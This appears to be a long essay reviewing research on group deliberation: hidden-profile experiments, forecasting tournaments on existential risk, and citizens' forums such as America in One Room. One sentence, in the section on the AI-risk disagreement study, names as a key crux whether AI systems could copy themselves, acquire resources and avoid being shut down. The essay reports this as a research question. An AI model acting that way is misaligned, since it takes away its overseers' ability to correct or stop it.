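Participants in these experiments usually have to remember what they read, which makes their task harder than that of a citizens' assembly, whose members can keep their documents and take notes. On the other hand, *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that groups may overlook fewer unshared facts if they believe their problem has a provable answer, and people discussing policy seldom have reason to believe this.

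### Genuine disagreement and devil's advocates

Stasser and Titus expected groups to share more information if their members disagreed at the start. They gave half the members of some groups information that favoured B and the other half information that favoured C. Only 12% of these groups chose A, compared with 24% of the groups in which every member's information favoured B. However, students did not always prefer the candidate their information favoured, and a later team calculated that at most 15 of the 57 groups had divided as intended.

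Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, avoided this problem by asking people which option they preferred before putting them into groups. Students in 135 groups of three chose between four applicants for a job as an airline pilot. The best applicant had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. In most groups, each member's information made the other three applicants look better.

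When all three members began with the same wrong preference, only two of 28 groups (7%) found the best applicant. When members disagreed but were all wrong, 12 of 46 groups (26%) did. When they disagreed and one of them already preferred the best applicant, 26 of 42 groups (62%) succeeded. All 19 groups whose members all had the full information chose correctly. Groups split two against one did no better or worse than groups in which each member preferred a different applicant.

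Disagreement seems to have helped mainly by keeping people talking. Groups that disagreed discussed the applicants for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. They also went back more often to facts that only one person had known. As a result, they talked more about the best applicant, even when nobody had preferred that person at first.

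The members who preferred the best applicant knew no more than the others and could not have proved their case alone, unlike someone who has solved the Paul and Linda puzzle and can explain every step. The group had to put the proof together as it talked. But the improvement from 7% to 26% was only just statistically significant, and about three-quarters of the groups whose members disagreed, but where nobody preferred the best applicant, still failed.

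Karadzhov and colleagues found that groups did better on the card task when their members started with different answers. This was also true of groups where none of those answers was correct. Both results fit Mercier and Landemore's view of disagreement, since people who want to persuade others have a reason to bring up facts that a group already in agreement would leave out.

If everyone agrees, the group could appoint someone to argue the other side, which is close to what Manin recommended. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but they also had more personal conflict. According to the paper, the benefit may be smaller when members' own information points more firmly to the wrong option. Faulmüller and colleagues cite an experiment in which an advocacy procedure stopped members from settling on a favourite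 too early. The groups shared more information but did not make better decisions.

In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a genuine dissenter prompted people to think of more and better solutions than a devil's advocate did. They did not test whether groups discover hidden facts.

One likely reason for the difference is that genuine dissenters often disagree because they know something the others do not. A devil's advocate chosen from the three people in the clinic example could mention the two advantages of site A that she knows, but would still have to learn the other four from the others. Her colleagues might also take her objections less seriously because they know she is playing a part. An advocate from outside the group, such as one of Manin's debaters, could spend weeks looking for such facts.

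### How talking can mislead a correct majority

In all these experiments, the researchers handed out the facts so that most people would begin with the wrong preference. Bauer and Haret (2026), in *You All Need to Hear This*, studied what happens when people come across facts at random. Their mathematical model has the following rules:

1. There is a fixed number of facts, each of which supports one of two options. The correct option is the one with more facts behind it.
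2. Each person learns the same number of facts, drawn at random, and votes for the option that more of them support.
3. Everyone sees which option has the majority. People who disagree with it reveal every fact they have for their own option that is not yet public.
4. Everyone accepts the new facts and votes again. This continues until nobody who disagrees with the majority has anything new to say.

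Suppose a city is choosing between a park and a road, and 60 facts favour the park while 40 favour the road. The table shows what happens in a very large group when each person starts with an odd number of facts, which prevents ties in the first vote.

| Facts each person starts with | First vote | After road supporters speak | Final vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 or fewer | Park | Road | Road |
| 41 to 63 | Park | Road | Park |
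| 69 to 79 | Park | Park | Park |

The first vote is correct because random facts are more likely to favour the park, so each person has a better than even chance of being right, as Condorcet's theorem requires.

If people start with 39 facts or fewer, talking reverses this result. The road supporters together know all 40 facts in favour of the road, and they share them with everyone. Nobody can know more than 39 facts in favour of the park, so everyone now votes for the road. Because everyone agrees, nobody mentions the remaining facts about the park.

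If people start with 41 to 63 facts, most of them still change their minds, but a few happen to have learned more than 40 facts about the park. They are now in the minority, so they speak up. Together they know all 60 facts in favour of the park, and once they reveal them, the whole group votes for it. A chair who ended the discussion after one round would leave the group with the wrong answer.

With 69 or more facts, most people know enough about the park to support it throughout, and with 81 or more, nobody supports the road even in the first vote. The theorem does not determine the outcome with 65 or 67 facts.

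Bauer and Haret think that when neither option is far ahead, the more realistic case is probably the one in which people know too little. They also simulated groups in which facts for one side were easier to find than facts for the other. Poorly informed groups did better when the facts for the correct option were somewhat harder to find, because its supporters then started out in the minority and so revealed what they knew. But when those facts were very hard to find, the correct option had hardly any supporters to speak for it.

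The model leaves out much of what goes wrong in the experiments. In the model, nobody lies, forgets a fact or refuses to believe one. All facts also count equally, and only people who disagree with the majority speak. In a real discussion, the park's supporters would probably have answered the road's supporters. If both sides had revealed their facts in the first round, everyone would have known all 100 facts and voted for the park. An adversarial debate would bring out both sides' facts in this way as long as both had to make their case, including the side that was already winning.

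The stubbornness that Faulmüller and colleagues observed would also change the result, because people who discounted facts favouring the road would be slower to abandon the park. But stubbornness would be just as likely to keep a wrong majority from changing its mind, so it is not a reliable remedy.

### What jurors who only listen cannot contribute

The jurors in Sutherland's forum would hear both sides, but only the facts that the advocates had found. Suppose the three people choosing a clinic site are jurors who may not speak, and the advocate for site A knows none of its six advantages. Each juror knows two of them, but all three will still vote for B. Adding hundreds of jurors with similar information would make the result look more convincing but would not improve it.

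A good advocate might find all six advantages, because she has a reason to look for them. The loss is therefore greatest for facts from jurors' own lives that an outsider would not think to ask about, such as the plumber's knowledge that a certain kind of pipe cracks in cold weather.

Letting the jurors talk freely would not reliably bring such facts out. In the pilot experiment, discussion rarely corrected groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference. It did most to uncover hidden facts when members disagreed, so jurors who disagree lose more by staying silent.

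Jurors could also share facts without having to persuade anyone, as witnesses do in court. Before the advocates spoke, organisers could ask each juror to write down anything relevant they knew, check the answers and give everyone the same list. The 78% success rate among people who read all three lists before choosing suggests that this could work, although they were choosing between invented candidates with only cinema vouchers at stake. Organisers could also tell the jurors which of them had experience of the subject. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* reviews research that found groups coordinate better when their members know who has which expertise.

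Some jurors would realise only after hearing the advocates that they knew something useful, so the organisers would need to collect facts again before the vote. By then many jurors would already have a preference, and might discount any new facts that contradicted it.

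## Forecasters rewarded for persuading each other

Many political arguments are about the future, such as whether a government will fall or a border dispute will turn violent. Nobody can prove a forecast during the argument, as they could prove the answer to a demonstrable problem, but events eventually show who was closer. Forecasting tournaments therefore let researchers study arguments that resemble political ones and still check the answers.

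### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance isn't simply wrong if it doesn't happen, so researchers score forecasts over many questions, often with the Brier score. For each question, they take the probability the forecaster gave each possible outcome, subtract 1 if that outcome happened or 0 if it did not, square the differences and add them up.

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the example of someone who puts the chance of an event at 90% and the chance of it not happening at 10%. If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and someone who says 50% to a yes-or-no question always gets 0.5.

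Exaggerating makes the expected score worse. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect an average score of 0.42 by saying 70%, but 0.50 by saying 90%. An advocate often has the opposite incentive, because sounding certain may help persuade an audience.

### Forecasting alone and in teams

In 2011, a research agency of the US intelligence services began a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to forecast world events. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock and their colleagues ran the winning entry, the Good Judgment Project, as an experiment. Over two years, volunteers gave probabilities on 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012. They could change each forecast until the question closed.

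In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned about 1,600 volunteers to one of three arrangements. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some joined online teams of up to 25. Team members could share news, explain their forecasts and criticise one another's. In the second year, the researchers dropped the arrangement in which people worked alone but saw others' forecasts, and limited teams to 15. They also gave some people in each arrangement about 45 minutes of training. The table shows average Brier scores for untrained people on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

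| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year, alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| First year, alone but seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| First year, in a team | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Second year, alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Second year, in a team | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

By the last week of the first year, team members' scores were about 30% lower (better) than those of people working alone, and by the last week of the second year they were nearly 40% lower. The researchers assigned people at random, so the difference is unlikely to be due to better forecasters choosing to join teams.

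The teams' advantage could still have causes other than argument. The researchers taught only team members how to judge evidence, explain their forecasts and criticise constructively. Members also shared news articles, which would have helped even if nobody had argued about them. Everyone could see their own Brier score on a leader board, but team members could also see how their team ranked, which may have made them try harder. Seeing other people's forecasts explains only part of the advantage. In the main analysis, which adjusted for question difficulty, people who saw others' forecasts did better than those working alone but worse than team members.

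Team members who commented more were somewhat more accurate, but that may be because well-informed people had more to say. In the first year, untrained teams started out little better than individuals and pulled ahead later. Members sharing news as it came in could explain this, although in the second year untrained teams were ahead from the first week.

The researchers put the 60 best forecasters from the first year, whom they called superforecasters, into five teams of 12. These teams did far better than any others, with an average score of 0.07 in the last week. But they also made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, and the researchers had no equally good forecasters working alone to compare them with. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) report in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that accuracy also depended on intelligence, political knowledge and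 open-mindedness, so talent and effort may explain much of these teams' success.

The project also ran prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as the forecast. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) lists both teams and markets among the reasons the project beat the simple average of the crowd. In 2017, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found that market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the forecasts people submitted. Teams did better than the markets only after the researchers adjusted the forecasts statistically, for example by giving more weight to recent ones and to people with good records. Traders can therefore produce accurate forecasts without giving one another reasons.

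### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Good Judgment Project rewarded forecasters for accuracy. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that also rewarded them for persuading others. The 169 participants were roughly half superforecasters and half experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. They estimated the chances of global catastrophes by 2100 and answered shorter-term questions.

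In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), one of the organisers described its four stages:

1. Everyone made forecasts privately.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. They could then revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to discuss their differences, and asked for new forecasts.
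4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again.

At every stage, participants explained their forecasts in writing, producing more than five million words. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the organisers paid cash prizes to those who did well. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the aim was to reward explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. But nobody knew the answers yet, so teammates could vote only for what seemed useful.

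The two sides disagreed most about the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The table shows the forecasts of the AI experts and the superforecasters.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Difference in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Experts' forecast divided by superforecasters' | 12 | about 8 |

The difference in percentage points halved, but the experts still thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. All of the narrowing came from the experts lowering their forecast. The superforecasters lowered theirs too, which moved them further from the experts' original view.

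Karger called persuasion "largely a wash" overall, and doubts that arguments explain even this much. Public attention to AI safety was growing at the time, which may have reassured the experts. According to a reader of the institute's report, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters also dropped out, so part of the change may reflect who stayed.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) likewise concluded that neither side had materially changed the other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) adds that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

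Karger followed the discussions as they happened. In some, an expert based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster asked why anyone should trust one philosopher's opinion, and the two made no progress. In others, someone pointed out a fact that another person had forgotten, and that person changed their forecast.

### Eight weeks spent looking for the source of a disagreement

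Some critics suspected that the two sides had not engaged enough to understand each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a smaller group in April and May 2023. The group had 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%, and 11 "concerned" participants, whom the researchers expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. The main question was now whether AI would cause extinction or a lasting collapse of civilisation by 2100.

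The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. During the calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions that events would usually settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100 as much as possible. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, and participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them.

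Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of them said they did so because governments or the public had started taking the risk more seriously, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

The question whose answer would do most to bring the two sides together was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opposing forecasters.

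Part of the reason is mathematical. People's current forecast should equal the average of the forecasts they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% saw a 20% chance of later raising this to 1%. That possibility alone would contribute 0.2 × 1%, or 0.2%, to the average, which is more than the current forecast. To be consistent, the sceptic can assign at most a 10% chance to such a change. People with very low forecasts must therefore expect most new evidence to leave their forecasts roughly unchanged.

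Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main problem. When the researchers asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, people's summaries of their opponents' arguments mostly matched what the opponents had written. But a commenter on a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Some participants also complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

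### Were the more accurate forecasters more persuasive?

Nobody can yet score the forecasts for 2100, but in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 short-term questions from the tournament's 172. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate.

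The more accurate group varied by subject. Both underestimated progress in AI, but the experts less so. On four tests of AI ability, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results that occurred, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. Both were too optimistic about green technology, but the superforecasters were closer. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

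The experts were therefore more accurate about AI progress, yet they were the ones who moved towards the other side on AI risk. These two results concern different questions, so they don't show that the less accurate side was more persuasive. Someone can be right about how fast a technology will improve and wrong about how dangerous it will be. Across all participants, short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with long-term forecasts of risk. Participants also couldn't have used these scores to decide whom to believe, because the answers came only after the tournament ended.

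Combining the forecasts had a clearer benefit than trying to reach agreement. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual forecast. Individuals did no better than the simple rules of predicting no change or continuing the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly.

### Why so few people changed their minds

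Several participants in the 2022 tournament blamed the format or a lack of effort. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. Feedback from teammates, "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames", often took more than a week, and by then this person had forgotten the reasoning behind the forecast. Another, who had wanted to set up calls, doubted they had ever had a conversation in a comment thread that changed both people's views. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn.

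Rosenberg and colleagues quote two other participants. Damien Laird noticed that people wrote fewer comments as the tournament went on. Peter McCluskey had spent so much time with people who took AI seriously that he was unprepared to argue with intelligent people who thought it was mostly hype.

The follow-up addressed many of these complaints by providing calls, moderators and hourly pay, but the two sides still barely converged, so lack of effort is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, the organisers had chosen these 22 people because they expected them to disagree strongly, so the group may have been unusually hard to persuade.

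Commenters on the follow-up argued about what this failure means. One, who had taken part in the original tournament, thought that a long argument is probably weak if careful people spend hours on it and remain unconvinced. Another replied that the organisers had selected the sceptics because they disagreed with the argument. One of the sceptics answered that they could still have raised their forecasts by a few points if they had found holes in their own thinking. But the sceptics hadn't convinced the concerned group either, so counting a failure to persuade against an argument would count against both sides.

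Different starting assumptions explain part of the disagreement. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others. In the original tournament, people who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to do so for biological and nuclear risks, which suggests that their general view of the world's fragility influenced all three estimates.

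However, many people who worked on the Paul and Linda puzzle also began with a strong assumption, and gave it up when someone showed them a proof. Nobody in the tournament could offer a comparable proof about 2100. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments were useful for forecasting, but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. On extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, for which there is a long historical record, experts and superforecasters gave nearly identical forecasts. This suggests that they disagreed less when both sides could consult the same record, but it doesn't show that evidence persuaded them, since they may have agreed from the start.

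This also limits what Mercier's account of discussion can predict. He expects the best-defended opinion to gain support when people disagree and can answer one another. The participants could argue with each other for months and had money at stake, but neither opinion gained much support. Being able to reply may not help people who cannot agree on what would make one opinion better defended than another.

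The lack of early feedback may also have contributed. Questions in the Good Judgment Project stayed open for an average of 102 days, so forecasters soon learned when they had been wrong. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had identified slow feedback as a problem for such forecasts before the persuasion tournament began. Karger and colleagues later suggested that people look for evidence that supports their views when events are unlikely to prove them embarrassingly wrong. In support, they point out that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried others were about the long-term risk.

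Confirmation bias would explain this pattern, but so would a sincere belief that the danger lies further ahead. To test the effect of feedback, organisers would have to give some teams early scores on related short-term questions and see whether those teams changed their long-term forecasts more than others did.

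## Citizens discussing policy: Colorado, deliberative polls, a citizens' jury and Oregon's initiative reviews

Citizens' forums ask ordinary people what a government should do. Their members argue about facts, forecasts and values at once, so no later event can show who was right the way the 2024 price of hydrogen did for the forecasters. Researchers instead measure how far opinions move, what people learn and whether their views fit together. In Oregon, they also tested whether voters' factual beliefs were correct.

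### Like-minded groups in Colorado

In 2005, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and two researchers on decision-making, David Schkade and Reid Hastie, brought together 63 people from Boulder, a mostly liberal city in Colorado, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. The researchers turned away people whose politics did not match their city's. Participants met in groups of about six people from the same city. They discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and recorded their opinions privately before and after.

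Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie reported in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007) that liberals became more liberal on all three issues and conservatives more conservative. The largest shift was in Colorado Springs, where people who had been roughly neutral about a treaty on global warming came to oppose it. Boulder's residents already supported the treaty and civil unions so strongly that they could hardly become more supportive. In a second paper, *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), the researchers also reported that opinions within the groups became more alike.

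This is group polarization, in which a like-minded group moves towards a more extreme version of its starting view after discussion. Sunstein had already called it "a striking empirical regularity" in *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999). He explains it in two ways.

One explanation is that people in a like-minded group mostly know arguments for the same side. Suppose each of six people knows two arguments for a treaty that nobody else in the group knows, and all six know the same single argument against it. Each person weighs two arguments against one before the discussion, and twelve against one after it. Nobody has lied or exaggerated, and it would be reasonable for all six to feel more certain if there were no other arguments. But people in Colorado Springs know other objections that the group hasn't heard.

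Sunstein's other explanation is that people want to fit in. Someone who thought of herself as a firm supporter of the treaty may find that the others are firmer, and take a stronger position to match them. Anyone with doubts may keep quiet, which makes the arguments even more one-sided. The private answers in Colorado also became more extreme, so people were not just pretending to agree with the group. This does not rule out Sunstein's explanation, however, because people can sincerely come to believe what those around them believe.

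The researchers did not form groups that mixed people from the two cities, so the experiment can't show whether the same people would have become more moderate if they had met the other side.

### Does it count as deliberation?

Landemore and Mercier argue that Sunstein's earlier work on group polarization concerns discussion among allies, not deliberation, which by their definition must weigh both sides. In deliberation as they describe it, one person argues for a view, a second examines the argument from the opposing side and answers it, and the first then examines the answer. By that standard, the Colorado groups weren't deliberating either if their members only added reasons on the same side.

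Sunstein anticipated this reply. He granted that if deliberation requires disagreement, "this is a serious question", but argued that even people who all fear global warming will differ on something and exchange opinions about it. Landemore and Mercier thought this conceded the main point. In their view, small differences among allies do not help if every argument still supports the same conclusion.

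The reply could make their claim untestable. If researchers decide whether a group deliberated only after seeing whether it reached a sensible result, no result can count against deliberation. To avoid this, they can judge from the members' opinions or a transcript, before looking at the result, whether people raised and answered opposing arguments. If groups that did so still became more extreme, or moved further from a known correct answer, that would be evidence against the claim. Landemore and Mercier also accept that a like-minded group can deliberate if it appoints a devil's advocate, so researchers could compare like-minded groups with and without one.

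A harder problem for Landemore and Mercier is that the definition leaves out conversations citizens often have with neighbours, colleagues and political allies. Sunstein's warning is about these conversations, and calling them "discussion" does not make them less common or less harmful. The Colorado result is what the argumentative theory predicts for people who agree. It is evidence against the assumption that talking about politics is good in itself, but Landemore and Mercier don't make that assumption.

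A recent experiment offers some support for their emphasis on opposing views. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 391 groups of three Americans discuss one of three contested policies by text chat: work requirements for Medicaid, live facial recognition by police or ending federal funding for public broadcasting. A language model scored the messages for how well people justified their views, how they treated opposing arguments and whether they looked for common ground. The 88 groups without members on opposite sides scored lower overall. The researchers had not planned to form such groups. They arose on two of the three policies because recruits' opinions were lopsided, so the policy discussed may explain part of the difference.

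### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to show what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly. It usually proceeds as follows:

1. Researchers survey a random sample of citizens before giving them any information.
2. An advisory committee whose members hold different political views checks the briefing materials, which set out arguments for and against each proposal.
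3. The participants meet, usually for a long weekend, and the organisers assign them to small groups at random. Moderators take each group through the arguments on both sides without revealing their own opinions.
4. Each group agrees on questions, which it puts to panels of competing experts in front of everyone.
5. The participants answer the original survey again, in private. They don't vote as a group or try to reach agreement.

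The design addresses both of Sunstein's explanations. The briefing and the experts supply arguments a group might not think of, and the private survey reduces the pressure to go along with others. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, examined small groups from 21 deliberative polls and found no routine or strong polarization.

### America in One Room

The best-known American example took place in Dallas in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes how 526 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They stayed in the same groups of about 13 throughout, and groups could send factual questions to neutral fact-checkers. A control group of 844 voters took essentially the same surveys but received no briefing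 and did not attend.

Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The table gives the average ratings for six that the parties had been far apart on.

| Proposal | Republicans before | Republicans after | Democrats before | Democrats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to come legally | 7.9 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
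| Keep protections for people brought to the country illegally as children | 4.6 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 4.2 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 3.3 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 2.7 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.5 | 3.0 | 8.1 | 7.9 |

The share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants return home first fell from 79% to 40%, while the share of Democrats who supported the bonds fell from 62% to 21%. Opinions therefore did not all move in one political direction. The control group hardly changed.

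The researchers classed 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarised, because many Democrats had chosen one end of the scale, many Republicans had chosen the other, and most of each party leaned towards its own end. The parties came significantly closer together than in the control group on 20 of the 26, counting the trade agreement, where the gap did not shrink significantly but Republicans crossed to the Democrats' side. On a few proposals, including the Green New Deal, the gap grew slightly.

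People who had started at 0 or 10 moved toward the middle of the scale on all 26 proposals. They could only move in that direction, so a second survey would have shown some of this change even without a discussion. But they moved significantly more than people in the control group who had also started at the extremes.

Participants also warmed towards the opposing party. On a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of the Republican Party rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of the Democratic Party rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings hardly changed.

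These results are nearly the opposite of Colorado's, but the groups differed in more than their mix of opinions. The Dallas participants also had briefing materials, moderators, experts and several days together, and the researchers did not vary these separately. In defence of the discussions, Fishkin and colleagues cite deliberative polls that tested such features individually and found little change among people who only received information.

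In one of those tests, in New Haven, Connecticut, Cynthia Farrar and colleagues had half the participants discuss an airport expansion first and the other half discuss how towns should share tax revenue. They compared the halves partway through to see what the formal sessions added to the briefing. The sessions barely changed opinions on the airport, which people already knew a great deal about, but changed opinions on tax sharing much more. Landemore and Mercier accept that the sessions had an effect, but point out that nobody recorded whether arguments caused it. Sessions at a deliberative poll also include answers from experts, so the effect isn't due to discussion alone.

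### Learning, agreeing and being right

Some of the change in Dallas may have come from correcting factual mistakes. Colorado Politics (2026) drew on Fishkin's book *Can Deliberation Cure the Ills of Democracy?* to explain the shift on immigration. Many Republican participants had worried that undocumented immigrants paid no taxes and might bring crime. They learned that these immigrants pay sales and Social Security taxes and have low crime rates.

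Both facts can be checked, so on these points the participants moved closer to the truth. But the explanation comes from the organiser, and the control group cannot show which facts changed people's minds. The facts also don't settle the policy. Someone could accept both and still think people who entered the country illegally should have to leave, because the law ought to apply equally to everyone.

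A smaller gap between the parties is even weaker evidence of accuracy. Both may improve by moving towards each other if the best policy lies between their starting positions, but a party that was right from the start gets worse by moving. If giving every newborn a bond were the best use of the money, for example, the weekend in Dallas would have moved Democrats away from the right answer and Republicans further away from it.

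Luskin and colleagues instead propose judging discussion by whether it moves people towards the opinions they would hold with unlimited information and time to reflect. This avoids having to say which policy is objectively best, but nobody can observe such opinions, so researchers can only look for signs that discussion is distorting people's views, such as polarization. Participants in a poll without polarization could still reach a mistaken conclusion.

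Fishkin and his colleagues offer deliberative polls as a way to clarify what the public wants, though they note that some theorists recommend such forums because they expect better decisions. For Fishkin and his colleagues' purpose, an informed change of mind is a success whether or not the new opinion is right.

### What lasted after Dallas

The researchers surveyed both groups again in July and October 2020 and after that year's presidential election. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined answers to the 26 polarised questions into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

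| Participants' average score | Before the weekend | Just after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All five subjects | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Most of the change had disappeared by July, and what remained was no longer distinguishable from the change in the control group. Warmth towards the other party also faded. Fishkin and colleagues reply that a deliberative poll is meant to advise on a decision while the arguments are fresh, so for that purpose it does not matter if people later return to their old opinions. The fading is still evidence about the cause. Facts about who pays taxes were as true in July 2020 as they had been in Dallas, so participants had forgotten such facts, stopped giving them weight or heard new arguments from their usual sources.

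Participants followed the election campaign more closely than the control group, and more of them thought their political opinions were worth listening to. They were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. They had not improved on that question by the end of the weekend, which suggests that they learned the answer later on their own. The researchers call this a "civic awakening".

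The largest difference was in how people planned to vote. In October 2020, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with 4 points in the control group. The weekend probably did not cause all of this difference, because participants were already better educated and slightly more liberal than the control group beforehand. To allow for this, the researchers used the control group to predict each participant's vote from their party, opinions and other characteristics before the event. Participants with moderately liberal scores still favoured Biden more than predicted. The result suggests that deliberation can affect people a year later, but a vote for either candidate can't be judged correct or incorrect.

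### The Bloomfield Track jury

In a deliberative poll, participants alternate between listening and talking. A citizens' jury in Australia in January 2000 mostly separated the two, which makes it the closest field test of whether discussion adds anything to listening.

The jury considered the Bloomfield Track, a controversial road through the Daintree rainforest in Far North Queensland. Its options ranged from surfacing the road with bitumen to closing it and letting the forest recover. Simon Niemeyer and Russell Blamey reported on the jury in *Deliberation in the Wilderness* (2005). According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, the jury lasted four days. The 12 jurors visited the road, received background briefings and questioned witnesses, then discussed the options among themselves. They completed surveys along the way, so the researchers could see when the jurors'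 opinions changed.

Goodin and Niemeyer reported in *When Does Deliberation Begin?* that most of the change came before the formal discussion. Some jurors had arrived worried that soil from the road was damaging the coral reef below it. Others thought the road was vital for tourism or for people in remote towns. Partway through the information phase, they were much less concerned about all of these things. During the discussion, jurors changed their minds to a similar degree on only one statement, that any decision about the road would leave them worse off. Three-quarters of them rated discussion as the least important reason for their change of mind.

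Goodin and Niemeyer concluded that seeing the site, concentrating on the issue and listening to experts had done the work of changing jurors' minds, while talking as a jury had done "virtually none of it". If that holds elsewhere, Sutherland's silent jurors would lose little by not talking. They would also be much cheaper to organise. Goodin and Niemeyer see private reflection as a way to extend deliberation to whole populations that could never meet.

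Twelve people considering one road are not enough to support this conclusion, and no second jury heard the evidence without going on to discuss it. Discussion also came last, after the jurors had cleared up their most obvious misunderstandings. If they had talked first, discussion might have received most of the credit.

The information phase also included much discussion. Besides talking over meals, jurors had to decide together what to ask the witnesses. Goodin and Niemeyer acknowledge this but reply that people in Queensland had been arguing about the road for years without changing their minds, so something else about the information phase must have made the difference. Landemore and Mercier suggest it was motivation. People may listen more carefully on a small jury, where their opinion counts, than when they hear the same argument on the news. Landemore and Mercier also think the survey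 may have influenced the jurors' own explanations, since it labelled the first phase as information and only the second as discussion.

Their other reply, that jurors listened better because they expected a discussion, bears most directly on Sutherland's proposal. But other things make people careful too. Fishkin and colleagues cite the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who found that people try harder to be accurate when they expect others to evaluate them, when they must justify a judgment, when it will become public, or when it will affect somebody's life. Sutherland's jurors would have only the last of these motives, because their votes would decide what became law but they would vote in secret and give no reasons.

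### When opinions moved in a larger experiment

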